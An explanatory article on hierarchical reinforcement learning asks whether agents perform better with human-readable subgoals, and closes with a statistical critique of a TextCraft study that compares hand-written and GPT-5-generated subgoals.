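# Do learned agents need interpretable subgoals to perform well?

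## What a subgoal is and what makes one interpretable

A subgoal is an intermediate target that an agent pursues on the way to its final goal. Many agents that learn from examples or from practice divide long tasks into subgoals. People write some of these by hand, and trained models generate others as words, code or rows of numbers that nobody can read. An agent with readable subgoals seems easier to supervise, because a person can inspect its plan and catch a mistake before the agent acts on it. It is less obvious whether the agent completes more of its tasks when people can understand its subgoals.

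TextCraft, a text-only simplification of the building game Minecraft, gives a small example. The agent types commands to collect raw materials and combine them according to a list of recipes, and it earns a reward only if it makes the assigned item. If the item is red wool, the agent needs one red dye and one white wool. White wool takes four pieces of string, and red dye takes a beetroot or one of several flowers. In *SCOPE* (2025), Lu, Seshadri and Suleman print one run of an agent they trained on such tasks. The agent first aimed for one red dye. It collected two pieces of string, which dye does not need, and then a beetroot, which it turned into dye. Its next target was one red dye and one white wool together, so it collected more string and crafted the wool. Its last target was the red wool.

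### Agents and how they learn

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over many steps to complete a task. Its policy is the learned rule it uses to pick the next action. Researchers usually write the policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In TextCraft, the state is the agent's inventory, and a good policy gives a high probability to crafting red wool once the inventory contains red dye and white wool.

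In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number, the reward, and training pushes the policy towards actions that increase the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Hutsebaut-Buysse, Mets and Latré (2022), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most control problems have sparse rewards. The agent receives nothing until it has grasped the object or reached the destination, so early on it mostly learns what does not work. TextCraft also has sparse rewards.

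Imitation learning instead starts from recordings of the task, and training raises the probability that the agent takes the recorded actions. The two methods are easy to combine. Lu and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate roughly half a million runs, then improved it with reinforcement learning. A program generated the runs, mixing in random actions at a rate of 10% to resemble messy human play.

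Success rate is the share of test episodes (complete attempts) in which the agent finishes the whole task. An agent that makes the dye and the white wool but never the red wool fails the episode.

### Managers, workers and completion tests

A hierarchical agent divides its decisions between two policies, a manager and a worker. The manager proposes a subgoal based on the current state and the final goal, and the worker picks actions based on the state and the subgoal. A completion test determines when the worker has finished. In Lu and colleagues' agent, this test is a few lines of Python that return 1 if the inventory holds at least the required quantity of each item in the subgoal, and 0 otherwise. The manager proposes the next subgoal when the test returns 1 or the worker reaches a step limit.

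Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), built an early version of this arrangement for a maze. They split the maze into quarters, and each quarter into quarters again, with a manager for every region. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current region. The lower level earned reward for carrying out the order, even when the order was a mistake, and earned nothing for reaching the manager's goal by disobeying. Lower levels could therefore become competent before the agent had ever found the goal. Dayan and Hinton noted that the lower levels need not "understand" their orders at first. After training, an order's meaning is how it changes the choices of the level that receives it. Anyone can read "north", but the mechanism would work just as well with orders that no person could read.

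Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave a more general formal treatment in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They defined an option, a course of action that lasts for several steps, as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states where the option can begin, π is the policy the agent then follows, and β(s) is the probability that the option stops in state s. For an option that opens a door, I contains the states with a door, π reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and β ends the option once the door is open. Some options also time out. An option doesn't need a target, since its policy may just run for a while and stop. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call options that have their own objective "subgoal options".

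### The forms a subgoal can take

- A state description names the condition to reach. In TextCraft, `{'birch planks': 6}` asks for at least six birch planks in the inventory.
- An image shows the scene as it should look, for instance a photograph of a desk with every block in the bin.
- A sentence gives an instruction. For a robot that has to find its way through a building, Klissarov and colleagues suggest "reach the stairs".
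- A line of code returns true when the agent has reached the target. Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals*, gave a robot arm targets such as `above(red, green)`, which holds when the red block is above the green one.
- A latent vector is a row of numbers with no built-in human meaning. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a game-playing agent whose manager communicates only in such vectors.

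The agent of Vezhnevets and colleagues compresses each screen of the game into a latent vector, its internal summary of the state. The manager's goal g is a direction in the space of these vectors. When the vector moves from s to s′, the worker earns an extra reward based on the cosine of the angle between s′ − s and g. The cosine is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers average this cosine over the last few steps. Training shapes the whole space, and nobody decides what any of its coordinates stands for.

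### Four properties that the word "interpretable" runs together

A subgoal is readable if a person can say what the agent is meant to do and why that should help. This is the narrow sense of "interpretable", and the word is clearest when used only in this sense. Suppose a crafting agent trying to make red wool displays the subgoal "make a loom first, since weaving needs one". This subgoal is readable, but the loom is useless because the TextCraft recipe for white wool uses only string. And if the worker ignores the subgoal and goes to collect a beetroot, the subgoal doesn't explain the agent's behaviour or help anyone predict it.

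A subgoal is predictable if a person who sees it knows what the agent will do next. Familiarity is enough for this. Suppose a quirk of training makes an agent collect string at every tenth step, and a display driven by the same step counter shows the number 7 at those moments. An observer who has watched for an hour can predict the action, even though the 7 doesn't describe anything, the worker never receives it, and the agent doesn't need the string.

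A subgoal is faithful if it reflects what determined the agent's behaviour, and an unreadable subgoal can be faithful. In the agent of Vezhnevets and colleagues, the manager's vector reaches the worker through a linear map without a constant term. The goal could lose its effect in this design only if the map settled on a fixed non-zero output. Without a constant term it cannot do so, and the goal therefore always influences the action. The manager occasionally sends a random vector to encourage exploration. That vector points towards something useful only by chance, and no one can read it or predict its effect, but it still influences what the worker does.

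*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic explanations, where people can understand the policy itself, from post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training. A post-hoc explanation can be easy to understand and still misdescribe the policy.

Finally, a subgoal is grounded if it corresponds to something in the environment that helps reach the goal. If we encrypt the target "one red dye and one white wool" and pass it to a worker that has learned to pursue only the final goal, the encrypted text still specifies a real and useful inventory. But nobody can read it, and it doesn't help predict the worker's next move because it has no effect on the worker.

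These cases are contrived, and most real subgoals have several of the properties to some degree. In the red wool run, for example, the subgoal "one red dye" is readable and grounded, but no reader would have predicted from it that the worker would begin by collecting string.

### Who made the subgoal, and who can read it

None of the four properties depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the subgoal, since people can write subgoals that others don't understand and machines can write them in plain English.

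| | People can read it | People cannot read it |
|---|---|---|
| A person made it | `holding(red)`, a condition that Prakash and colleagues defined for a robot arm | A target position for a robot arm, entered by an engineer as a row of joint angles |
| A machine made it | "Reach the stairs", proposed by a language model | A direction vector from the manager of Vezhnevets and colleagues |

Some agents fit more than one row. Prakash and colleagues chose the conditions and the list of possible subgoals themselves, but a search program orders the subgoals for each task. The columns aren't sharply separated either. In the study by Lu and colleagues, both the hand-engineered and the model-generated subgoals are inventory lists. For a birch trapdoor, the researchers' rule gives four planks and one log, then eight planks, then two trapdoors and two planks. The language model gives one log, then six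 planks, then one trapdoor. The researchers call the model's subgoals "far less interpretable", although a newcomer might well find the shorter list easier to follow.

Many studies compare a person's clear subgoals with a machine's obscure ones, so they change both who wrote the subgoals and whether people can read them. Lu and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found a success rate two percentage points higher with hand-engineered subgoals, but we can't tell from that gap alone whether authorship or readability produced it. A cleaner experiment would change only one of the two. For example, it could give the worker the same machine-made subgoals in words and in a code nobody can read, or compare sentences written by a person with sentences written by a model.

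### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer or action. For the red wool task, a model might write that it needs dye, that a beetroot will give dye, that it also needs white wool, and that four pieces of string will give the wool. This looks much like the manager's side of the run above, because in both cases a machine divides a long problem into ordered steps.

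In a hierarchical agent, a worker acts on the subgoal, and a completion test compares the result with the target. A step in a reasoning trace may have neither a worker nor a test. The model can write "now I have the dye" while the inventory is empty, and carry on. The step can still affect the answer, because the model produces later text from input that includes earlier text, but it isn't guaranteed to, and any effect may not depend on what the words mean.

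In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for robots. They write that completing a task depends on physical effects, not on producing a plausible description or sequence of actions. In their example of a robot that has to pick up a mug, the task record separates attempted grasps from confirmed ones, because the gripper can close without holding the mug.

Training can widen the difference between a subgoal and a step that a language model writes down. Dayan and Hinton's lower levels earned reward for reaching the subgoal, which tied their behaviour to it. When a language model earns reward only for a correct final answer, the reward doesn't directly require it to write true steps or to use them. An engineer can turn the steps into subgoals in the full sense by passing each one to a worker and testing the outcome.

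### Early hierarchies and the hope of understanding agents through them

Programs used subgoals long before they learned them. According to the lecture notes *The General Problem Solver*, the 1959 report by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon on their General Problem Solver described a program that set up goals and subgoals and resolved them. Sutton and colleagues trace AI work on extended courses of action back to at least the early 1970s, mainly in planners modelled on STRIPS, a program that searches for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal.

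Readable subgoals could lead even these planners to do work they then had to undo. Gerald Sussman described a case with three blocks, in which C sits on A, B stands beside them, and the task is to stack A on B on C. The obvious subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C", and both are easy to read and true of the finished tower. But a planner that completes "A on B" first, by the direct route, has to take A off again before it can move B. If it instead starts by putting B straight onto C, it buries A under both blocks and has to remove them to reach it.

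When agents began to learn, designers still supplied the hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues describe two such schemes from the late 1990s. Hierarchies of Abstract Machines are partial programs that fix some decisions and leave the agent to learn the others. In MAXQ, the designer lays out the subtasks and the agent learns how to carry them out. The person who wrote such a hierarchy could presumably read it, but we can't assume this when agents invent their own subgoals, as the manager of Vezhnevets and colleagues does.

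Despite this change, researchers still hope that hierarchy will make agents understandable. Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues list "increased interpretability" among its possible benefits. Klissarov and colleagues think that a person could follow and correct a robot at the level of steps such as "reach the stairs", whereas the forces on its joints would mean very little to that person. Designers mostly had other aims. Saulières notes that hierarchical reinforcement learning began as a way to improve performance and generalisation. He selected the works in his survey for their relevance to explanation, and counts 12 of the 20 hierarchical ones as concerned with interpretability. Vezhnevets and colleagues did try to show that their agent's subgoals were interpretable. For each goal vector in the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, they looked for the later state that best matched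 its direction, and found that the most frequent matches were useful waypoints. However, they interpreted the vectors themselves, after the fact and in a single room. Prakash and colleagues call their framework "very interpretable" because its two levels communicate in conditions that a person can inspect and rearrange, but they left experiments with human subjects for later.

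## What theory says an agent needs from a subgoal

In principle, an agent could do without subgoals. Klissarov and colleagues note that single actions are always enough to represent an optimal policy, so a hierarchy cannot raise the best possible performance and can only make good behaviour easier to find or carry out. The formal work on subgoals describes when hierarchy helps in these ways, and little of it mentions people.

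### When decomposition pays

Suppose a task splits into n subtasks that the agent must complete in order, and let pⱼ be the probability that it completes subtask j once it has completed the earlier ones. It then gets through the whole sequence with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, compare this product with the agent's chance of doing the task without dividing it. Decomposition improves success if

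P(full task) < p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probabilities of completing each subgoal multiply, so five subgoals at 0.90 each give 0.90⁵ = 0.59, and five at 0.95 each give 0.77. An agent that completes the undivided task 70% of the time should therefore use the decomposition at 0.95 per subgoal but not at 0.90.

Dividing a task into subgoals does not by itself make an agent more likely to finish it. A language model that must take ten correct actions in a row, and gets each one right with probability 0.949, finishes with probability 0.59. If we group the actions in pairs and call each pair a subgoal, the model completes each subgoal with probability 0.90, and its probability of finishing the task is still 0.59. Any gain has to come from better odds on the individual actions. Hsiao and colleagues expect a narrower context to improve those odds. For example, a model that is booking a trip could be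 given only the flight tool and the traveller's request while it chooses a flight. If this raises the probability of getting each action right to 0.975, the probability of finishing rises to 0.78. The effect of context was a hypothesis, which they then tested with a system called ProcLLM.

Completion tests can also help, because an agent that notices a failed subgoal can retry it. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, a failure does no damage, and the second attempt is independent of the first, then allowing one retry raises the probability of completing a subgoal to 0.99 and of completing all five to about 0.95. An agent that checks only the final result has to start again from the beginning if any subgoal fails.

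The inequality assumes that completing every subtask completes the task. An agent might succeed every time at "make a loom" and get no closer to obtaining red wool. The inequality also has no term for readability, so if a worker is equally likely to complete each subgoal in English and in code, the product of those probabilities is the same.

### The constraint argument

Requiring subgoals to be readable can lower the best expected return an agent can achieve, but cannot raise it. Let G be the set of all subgoals a manager could send, R the subset that people can read, and J(X) the best expected return an agent can achieve with subgoals from the set X. An agent that may use all of G can also follow any strategy that uses only R, so J(R) ≤ J(G).

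Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, make this argument for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone has judged each classifier interpretable or not, without looking at the training data. The lowest error among the interpretable classifiers then can't be below the lowest error among all of them.

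However, an agent restricted to certain subgoals can still match the best performance of an unrestricted one. In *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) limited the manager to subgoals that the worker could reach within k steps. They proved that this preserves the optimal hierarchical policy in a deterministic environment. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) explains why. Suppose the manager names a distant place and the worker takes the best route towards it. After k steps the worker has reached some nearer place, and the manager could have produced the same k actions by naming that place instead. By the same logic, a readable vocabulary doesn't reduce optimal performance if, for every unreadable subgoal worth sending, some readable one makes the worker do the same thing.

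The argument also concerns only the optimum, which a trained agent rarely reaches. Dziugaite and colleagues split a classifier's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the set the learner chooses from. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a different classifier because data was limited. If the full set has an approximation error of 3% and an estimation error of 6%, and its interpretable subset has 5% and 2%, then learning from the subset gives a lower total error, 7% instead of 9%.

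This advantage fades with more data. If a learner picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, its estimation error is at most of the order of √(d/m), ignoring a confidence term. Here m is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest group of inputs that the set of classifiers can label in every possible way. When m is far larger than d, even the full set has little estimation error, so any difference in approximation error decides the result.

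Zhang and colleagues found a benefit of this kind when they restricted how far away an agent's subgoals could be, which improved learning in both deterministic and random environments. But this restriction did not require the subgoals to be readable, and a small set of unreadable subgoals can bring the same saving. The set must also suit the task. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which means the agent doesn't have to learn the motor control but fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

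Requiring a readable rule can make the search harder even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues use a rule made of three lists of conditions, where an input qualifies if it meets every condition on any one list. A person can read such a rule. It can also be written as a long chain of three-part "or" clauses, drawn from 64,000 possible combinations if there are 20 yes-or-no variables. An efficient algorithm can learn the long form, but none can always learn the short form unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most theorists believe to be different, are the same.

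### Rudin's reply, and whether it covers planning

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She argues that when data are structured and have meaningful features, complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but three rules using only age, sex and number of past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this result doesn't show that the rules match the best possible black box, but Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods do about as well as the rules on this problem.

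She also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by reading the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

All of this concerns prediction, but some of it should hold for planning too. TextCraft's inventories are structured data with meaningful features, and a developer who reads an agent's failed subgoals can find mistakes in the training runs, as Rudin's team did. Readable subgoals can't improve training in this way if it runs from start to finish without a person. Camera images and joint angles are further from Rudin's favourable case, although she thinks some forms of interpretability are possible in computer vision without losing accuracy.

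A small loss of accuracy also matters more in a long plan than in a single prediction. A classifier that is one percentage point less accurate makes one more mistake per hundred cases. But if a readable vocabulary lowers the success rate of each subgoal from 95% to 94%, the success rate of a task with twenty subgoals falls from 36% to 29%.

Requiring readable subgoals is less demanding than requiring a readable model. Rudin wants people to understand the whole classifier, so that its rules faithfully explain its output. In a hierarchical agent with readable subgoals, people only have to understand the messages between levels, and the worker can still be a neural network. This requirement probably reduces performance less, but it also guarantees less, since the worker may respond to a message in ways people wouldn't expect from its wording.

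### What a set of subgoals must be able to express

*Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known formal result on subgoal representations. In its framework, a function f compresses each state into a short vector. Every c steps, the manager picks a goal g in the space of these vectors, and the worker tries to reach a state whose vector is close to g. Ψ(s, g) denotes the behaviour that goal g produces in state s. The framework treats the goal as an identifier for a behaviour that the manager wants to trigger.

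If no goal triggers some useful behaviour, the agent loses reward. They measure this loss by comparing the best policy that works through Ψ with the best policy that can choose any behaviour:

SubOpt(Ψ) = the largest value, over all states s, of V*(s) − V_hier(s)

V*(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s under the unrestricted policy, and V_hier(s) is the same quantity under the hierarchical one.

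The bound is easiest to follow when the manager chooses a goal at every step. Take any state s and action a. Some goal should make the worker do something with nearly the same effect as a. "Nearly the same" means that the two probability distributions over the next state differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If such a goal exists for every state and action, then

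SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ 2γR_max ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. A second theorem extends the result to goals that last c steps, with a different constant.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Reward must depend only on the state, the manager must be optimal for the goals it has, and the condition must hold in every state and for every behaviour, including useless ones. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the constant multiplying ε is 19,800, but two policies can differ in value by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01.

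The bound does not depend on whether humans can read the goals. If we replace every goal with a code word and give the worker the key, the same behaviours remain available, so ε and the bound stay the same. A code that scattered neighbouring positions across the goal space could still slow down learning, because it would be harder for a neural network to generalise from one goal to the next.

Nachum and colleagues tested several representations on simulated robots, mostly an ant-like one that had to walk through mazes and push blocks. One version used the ant's x and y position as the goal space, which anyone can read. Another used the whole raw observation, which loses no information. On all but the simplest tasks, only the representation trained on their theory performed nearly as well as the x and y coordinates, and most of the alternatives made no progress. The raw observation did much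 worse than the coordinates, as one would expect if a small and relevant set of numbers is easier to learn. When the researchers plotted the learned vectors for a maze, the path had the shape of the corridor, even though nobody had told the system which inputs were coordinates. The readable goal space in this experiment also captured what mattered for the task, so the result can't show that readability itself helped.

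### Subgoals the worker can reach, at the right time

A set of subgoals can express everything useful and still fail if the worker can't carry them out. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) studies plans on a simplified map in which each region stands for many detailed states. It requires that if the map gives the agent a high probability of moving from region 1 to region 3, the agent has a way to make that move with high probability and in few steps. A good plan on a map that meets this condition translates into a near-optimal policy in the detailed environment. The regions could be named rooms or arbitrary clusters of states. Cipollone and colleagues do credit logical descriptions with meaningful labels for being easy to recombine and reuse. But most methods built on them lack strong guarantees, because it is difficult to match the labels to environments that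 behave randomly.

The agent also needs to know how close it must get to a subgoal, which a readable instruction such as "move the gripper to the cup" doesn't specify. Many workers are rewarded for coming within a fixed distance of the subgoal. Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if this distance is too small, a worker early in training almost never succeeds and has nothing to learn from, while if it is too large, the worker learns clumsy control. They set the distance from the worker's own record, for example at the value that a quarter of its last 1,000 attempts came within on each coordinate. At least one such setting matched or improved the success rate in nearly all the combinations of task, algorithm and starting distance they tried.

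A further loss comes from sticking to a subgoal for too long. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, work through a small grid where the agent loses one point per step, with the same subtasks available throughout:

| | Manager waits until each subtask ends | Manager reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to wait | −12 | −11 |
| Trained to reconsider | −14 | −8 |

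Better timing saves four of the twelve steps without changing the list of subtasks. Commitment still helps during training, because it takes the agent to places it would rarely reach by choosing each action independently.

### When a plan changes what the agent does

Even a reachable and well-timed subgoal may have no effect, because the worker would have done the same thing without it. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the redundancy principle, that an explicit plan should affect behaviour only when it carries information about the decision that isn't already in the observation. It covers vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions.

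Their redundancy score is

R = 1 − H(y|c) / ln m

Here y is the decision, such as which of two bowls to pick up, m is the number of options, and c is the internal representation of the image and instruction passed to the part of the model that produces the actions. To estimate H(y|c), the researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts y from c, and measure its error, the average cross-entropy on new cases. The score assumes that the options are equally common overall. It ranges from 0 for a probe that can only guess, which has an error of ln m, to 1 for a perfect probe, which has an error of 0.

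With two options, ln m is 0.693. If H is 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.693 = 0.86, which means the observation nearly determines the choice and a plan can add little. If H is 0.65, the score is 0.06, and the observation leaves the choice almost entirely open.

A manager that receives the same observations as the worker cannot give it new information about the world. Its plan can still settle a choice that the observation leaves open, preserve something the agent observed earlier, or do a calculation that the worker does badly. Cercola and colleagues tested the role of memory by hiding the target object partway through a simulated task. A robot that kept its early plan succeeded up to 36 percentage points more often than the unmodified model. The advantage disappeared when the object stayed visible or vanished only late in the task.

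A plan can change an agent's behaviour without improving its success rate. In TextCraft, for example, a subgoal can determine whether the agent makes dye from a beetroot or a red flower, but both ingredients work.

The most direct test of the principle used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, with instructions that didn't name the target. In the original demonstrations, the robot's choices were habitual, so the scene largely predicted which bowl it would take, and the redundancy score was 0.47. The researchers then replaced them with pairs of demonstrations in which the robot took different bowls in the same scene, which lowered the score to 0.00. They kept the underlying model, benchmark and training procedure the same.

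To measure the plan's effect, they had it specify each bowl in turn and looked at the episodes in which the robot grasped something. After the habitual demonstrations, the robot reached the first bowl 90% of the time when the plan specified it, and still did so 71% of the time when the plan specified the second, an effect of only 0.19. After the paired demonstrations, it reached the specified bowl 97% of the time for the first and 67% for the second, and the effect rose to 0.65. The effect increased in all six training runs. In a separate series with five mixtures of old and new demonstrations, it grew each time redundancy fell.

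This supports the principle, with some reservations. The new demonstrations also gave the robot more practice with the bowl it had tended to ignore, which may account for part of the increase. The principle predicted the direction of the change much better than its size, since none of the four numerical predictions that the researchers had registered in advance came true. Adding the plan also lowered the robot's rate of successful grasps, by 27 percentage points even when the plan was not redundant.

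## The TextCraft experiment on hand-written and model-generated subgoals

Lu and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on two sets of TextCraft subgoals, one from a rule the researchers wrote and the other from a program that a language model wrote. The agent completed 58% of its tasks with the hand-written subgoals and 56% with the model-generated ones, which the researchers consider much harder to interpret. They also tried vaguer subgoals, wrong subgoals and no subgoals.

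Lu and colleagues designed SCOPE mainly to make planning cheaper by avoiding the delay and expense of querying a large language model throughout a task, as many agents do. SCOPE queries one only before training starts.

### The game

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextCraft to test agents on tasks that divide naturally into parts. The agent receives a list of crafting commands, many of which are irrelevant to its task. The list for red wool, for example, includes recipes for a crossbow and a white bed. The agent also has to work out which items it can collect and which it must make. An impossible command leaves the inventory unchanged.

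The depth of the recipe tree measures how hard a task is. To make a beehive, a depth-2 task, the agent first has to craft ingredients such as planks. Prasad and colleagues tested their agent on about 200 tasks of depth 2 to 4.

### Where the two sets of subgoals came from

Lu and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5 a random sample of 50 demonstrations and asked it for a consistent way to divide each one into subgoals. Each subgoal had to be a required inventory, the last had to be the target item, and there had to be fewer subgoals than actions. GPT-5 worked through some examples, then wrote its method as a Python function. The function reads the recipes from a demonstration, works backwards from the target to count how much of each ingredient the target requires, and sorts the items so that ingredients come before the things made from them.

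GPT-5 also wrote the completion test. The researchers used the two functions to cut every demonstration into pieces, each ending where the agent reached a subgoal. This needed no further calls to the language model.

The hand-engineered rule is simpler. Each time the player in a demonstration crafts an intermediate item, the rule records the whole inventory at that moment as a subgoal. The last subgoal is the inventory that contains the target item.

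### How the agent learned to use them

The worker first learned to imitate the demonstrations. If s is the current inventory, g̃ the subgoal, I the list of crafting commands and a the action in the demonstration, training minimised

−Σ log π_worker(a | s, g̃, I)

which means that it raised the probability of the demonstrated action given the subgoal.

The worker then practised by reinforcement learning in a world model, a learned simulator of the game. In this simulator, a neural network predicted whether a command was valid, and ordinary code updated the inventory. The worker made several attempts at a subgoal from each starting point. If an attempt succeeded after n actions, each action received a weight of 1/n. Actions in failed attempts received 0. Training then made the weighted actions more likely. Because actions in shorter successes counted for more, the worker learned to avoid detours.

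The manager went through the same two stages, first learning to reproduce the sequence of subgoals in each demonstration. Then it practised in a second simulator, where each proposed subgoal counted as one move. The trained worker attempted the subgoal, and the manager saw the resulting inventory, or the old one if the worker failed. Each subgoal in a sequence that ended with the target item received a weight of 1/l, where l is the number of subgoals in the sequence, so the manager learned to prefer short plans.

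During this practice the manager made up its own subgoals. The two sets were therefore only starting points, and the finished managers may have moved away from them. Lu and colleagues compared the success rates of the finished agents, but not the readability of the subgoals those agents proposed.

### A birch trapdoor, divided twice

One birch log makes four planks, and six planks make two trapdoors. The agent therefore needs two logs and has two planks left over. In the demonstration, the simulated player first tries to craft birch slabs with an empty inventory and fails. It then collects two logs, crafts planks twice and makes the trapdoors.

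| | Hand-engineered | Model-generated |
|---|---|---|
| First subgoal | 4 planks and 1 log | 1 log |
| Second subgoal | 8 planks | 6 planks |
| Third subgoal | 2 trapdoors and 2 planks | 1 trapdoor |

Each hand-engineered subgoal ends with one crafting step. The worker completes the first by collecting two logs and turning one into planks, the second by turning the other log into planks, and the third by crafting the trapdoors.

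With the model-generated subgoals, the worker completes the first subgoal once it has one log. The second asks for six planks, but one log gives only four, so the worker has to notice the shortage and fetch another log. It then has eight planks, which satisfies the second subgoal. The third asks for one trapdoor, which is all the task requires.

The single log looks like an arithmetic error. Working through GPT-5's function by hand gives two logs, because each log makes four planks and the task needs six. The lists that Lu and colleagues print for this task and three others are identical to those in GPT-5's first answer, which it gave before it wrote the function. The subgoals used in training may therefore have differed slightly from the published examples.

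### The results

| What guided the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hand-engineered subgoals, with a tuned manager | 0.58 |
| Model-generated subgoals, with a tuned manager | 0.56 |
| No subgoals, only the final target | 0.28 |
| A fixed list of hand-engineered subgoals, with no manager | 0.24 |
| Model-generated subgoals with 25% of item names changed | 0.09 |
| Model-generated subgoals with all item names changed | 0.02 |

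In another variant, the researchers removed the quantities from the model-generated subgoals. They plot this variant's success rate but don't give the number. They describe a clear decline in success from hand-engineered subgoals to model-generated ones, then to subgoals without quantities, and then to no subgoals.

They also compared SCOPE with ADaPT, Prasad and colleagues' agent. In ADaPT, a language model first tries to do the whole task. If it reports failure, a planner divides the task into a few steps written in English, and the agent attempts each step in the same way, dividing it again if necessary. ADaPT completed 52% of tasks when it used GPT-3.5. SCOPE completed 56% with a network of 11 million parameters, and took 3.0 seconds per game compared with ADaPT's 164.4.

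ADaPT's score depends heavily on which language model it uses. Lu and colleagues report 58% with GPT-4o or Mistral Small 3, 43% with GPT-4o mini, 13% with a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and 0% with Claude 3 Haiku. All of these versions plan in readable English, so readability can't explain the differences.

SCOPE's four-point lead over the GPT-3.5 version of ADaPT is also weak evidence about whether subgoals need to be readable. SCOPE trained on roughly half a million demonstrations, whereas ADaPT uses prompts with a few examples. Their test tasks may have differed in difficulty too. ADaPT's 52% matches the figure that Prasad and colleagues published for their own test set, while SCOPE was tested on a new batch of problems that Lu and colleagues generated. Prasad and colleagues found that ADaPT completed 78% of depth-2 tasks but only 39% of depth-3 tasks, so moving a tenth of all the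 tasks from depth 3 to depth 2 would raise its score by about four points, as much as SCOPE's lead.

### Is the two-point gap real?

Lu and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems for testing. If we treat the two agents' results as independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 1000 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 1000) = 0.022

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about −2 to +6 percentage points. The result is compatible with a six-point advantage for the hand-engineered subgoals, no difference, or a small advantage for the model-generated ones. The researchers would have needed about 9,600 problems per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of two points.

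If both agents faced the same 1,000 problems, comparing their results problem by problem could give a narrower interval. The two-point gap would then be statistically significant if the agents had different outcomes on fewer than about 10% of the problems. Agents that succeeded independently at these rates would differ on 49%. Lu and colleagues don't report how often their agents differed, so we can't make this comparison.

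The interval also leaves out variation between training runs. Two agents that learn from identical subgoals can end up with different success rates, because their networks start from different random numbers and practise on different attempts. Researchers usually check for this by repeating the training with several random seeds, but Lu and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. Repeated runs are common even for agents that need no training. For instance, Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran each of their configurations, including those on TextCraft, with three seeds.

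The larger differences are much more reliable. On the same assumptions, the interval for the gap between model-generated subgoals and no subgoals runs from 24 to 32 points. Chance variation in training could explain part of a gap that large, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that subgoals helped this agent, but almost no evidence about whether hand-written subgoals helped it more than model-generated ones.

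### Were the model's subgoals harder to read?

Lu and colleagues call the hand-engineered subgoals "fully explainable" and the model-generated ones "far less interpretable". These are their own judgements. They didn't define a measure of readability or ask anyone to read the subgoals, explain them or predict the agent's behaviour from them.

The paper's examples don't clearly support the labels. For black terracotta, GPT-5 listed eight terracotta, then one black dye, then eight black terracotta. The hand-engineered rule listed the terracotta and dye together, then the black terracotta. Most people would find both lists easy to follow.

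The crossbow is a harder case. It takes two string, three sticks, an iron ingot and a tripwire hook, and the hook takes another stick, another ingot and a plank. GPT-5's list is two string, four sticks, two iron ingots, one warped plank, one tripwire hook and one crossbow. It is easy to follow, although a reader has to work out that the fourth stick is for the hook. The hand-engineered list has seven entries. One is two string, two bamboo and two sticks, which is the inventory of a player halfway through turning bamboo into sticks. The last is the crossbow plus three warped planks and a spare hook, but the task doesn't need the planks or the spare hook.

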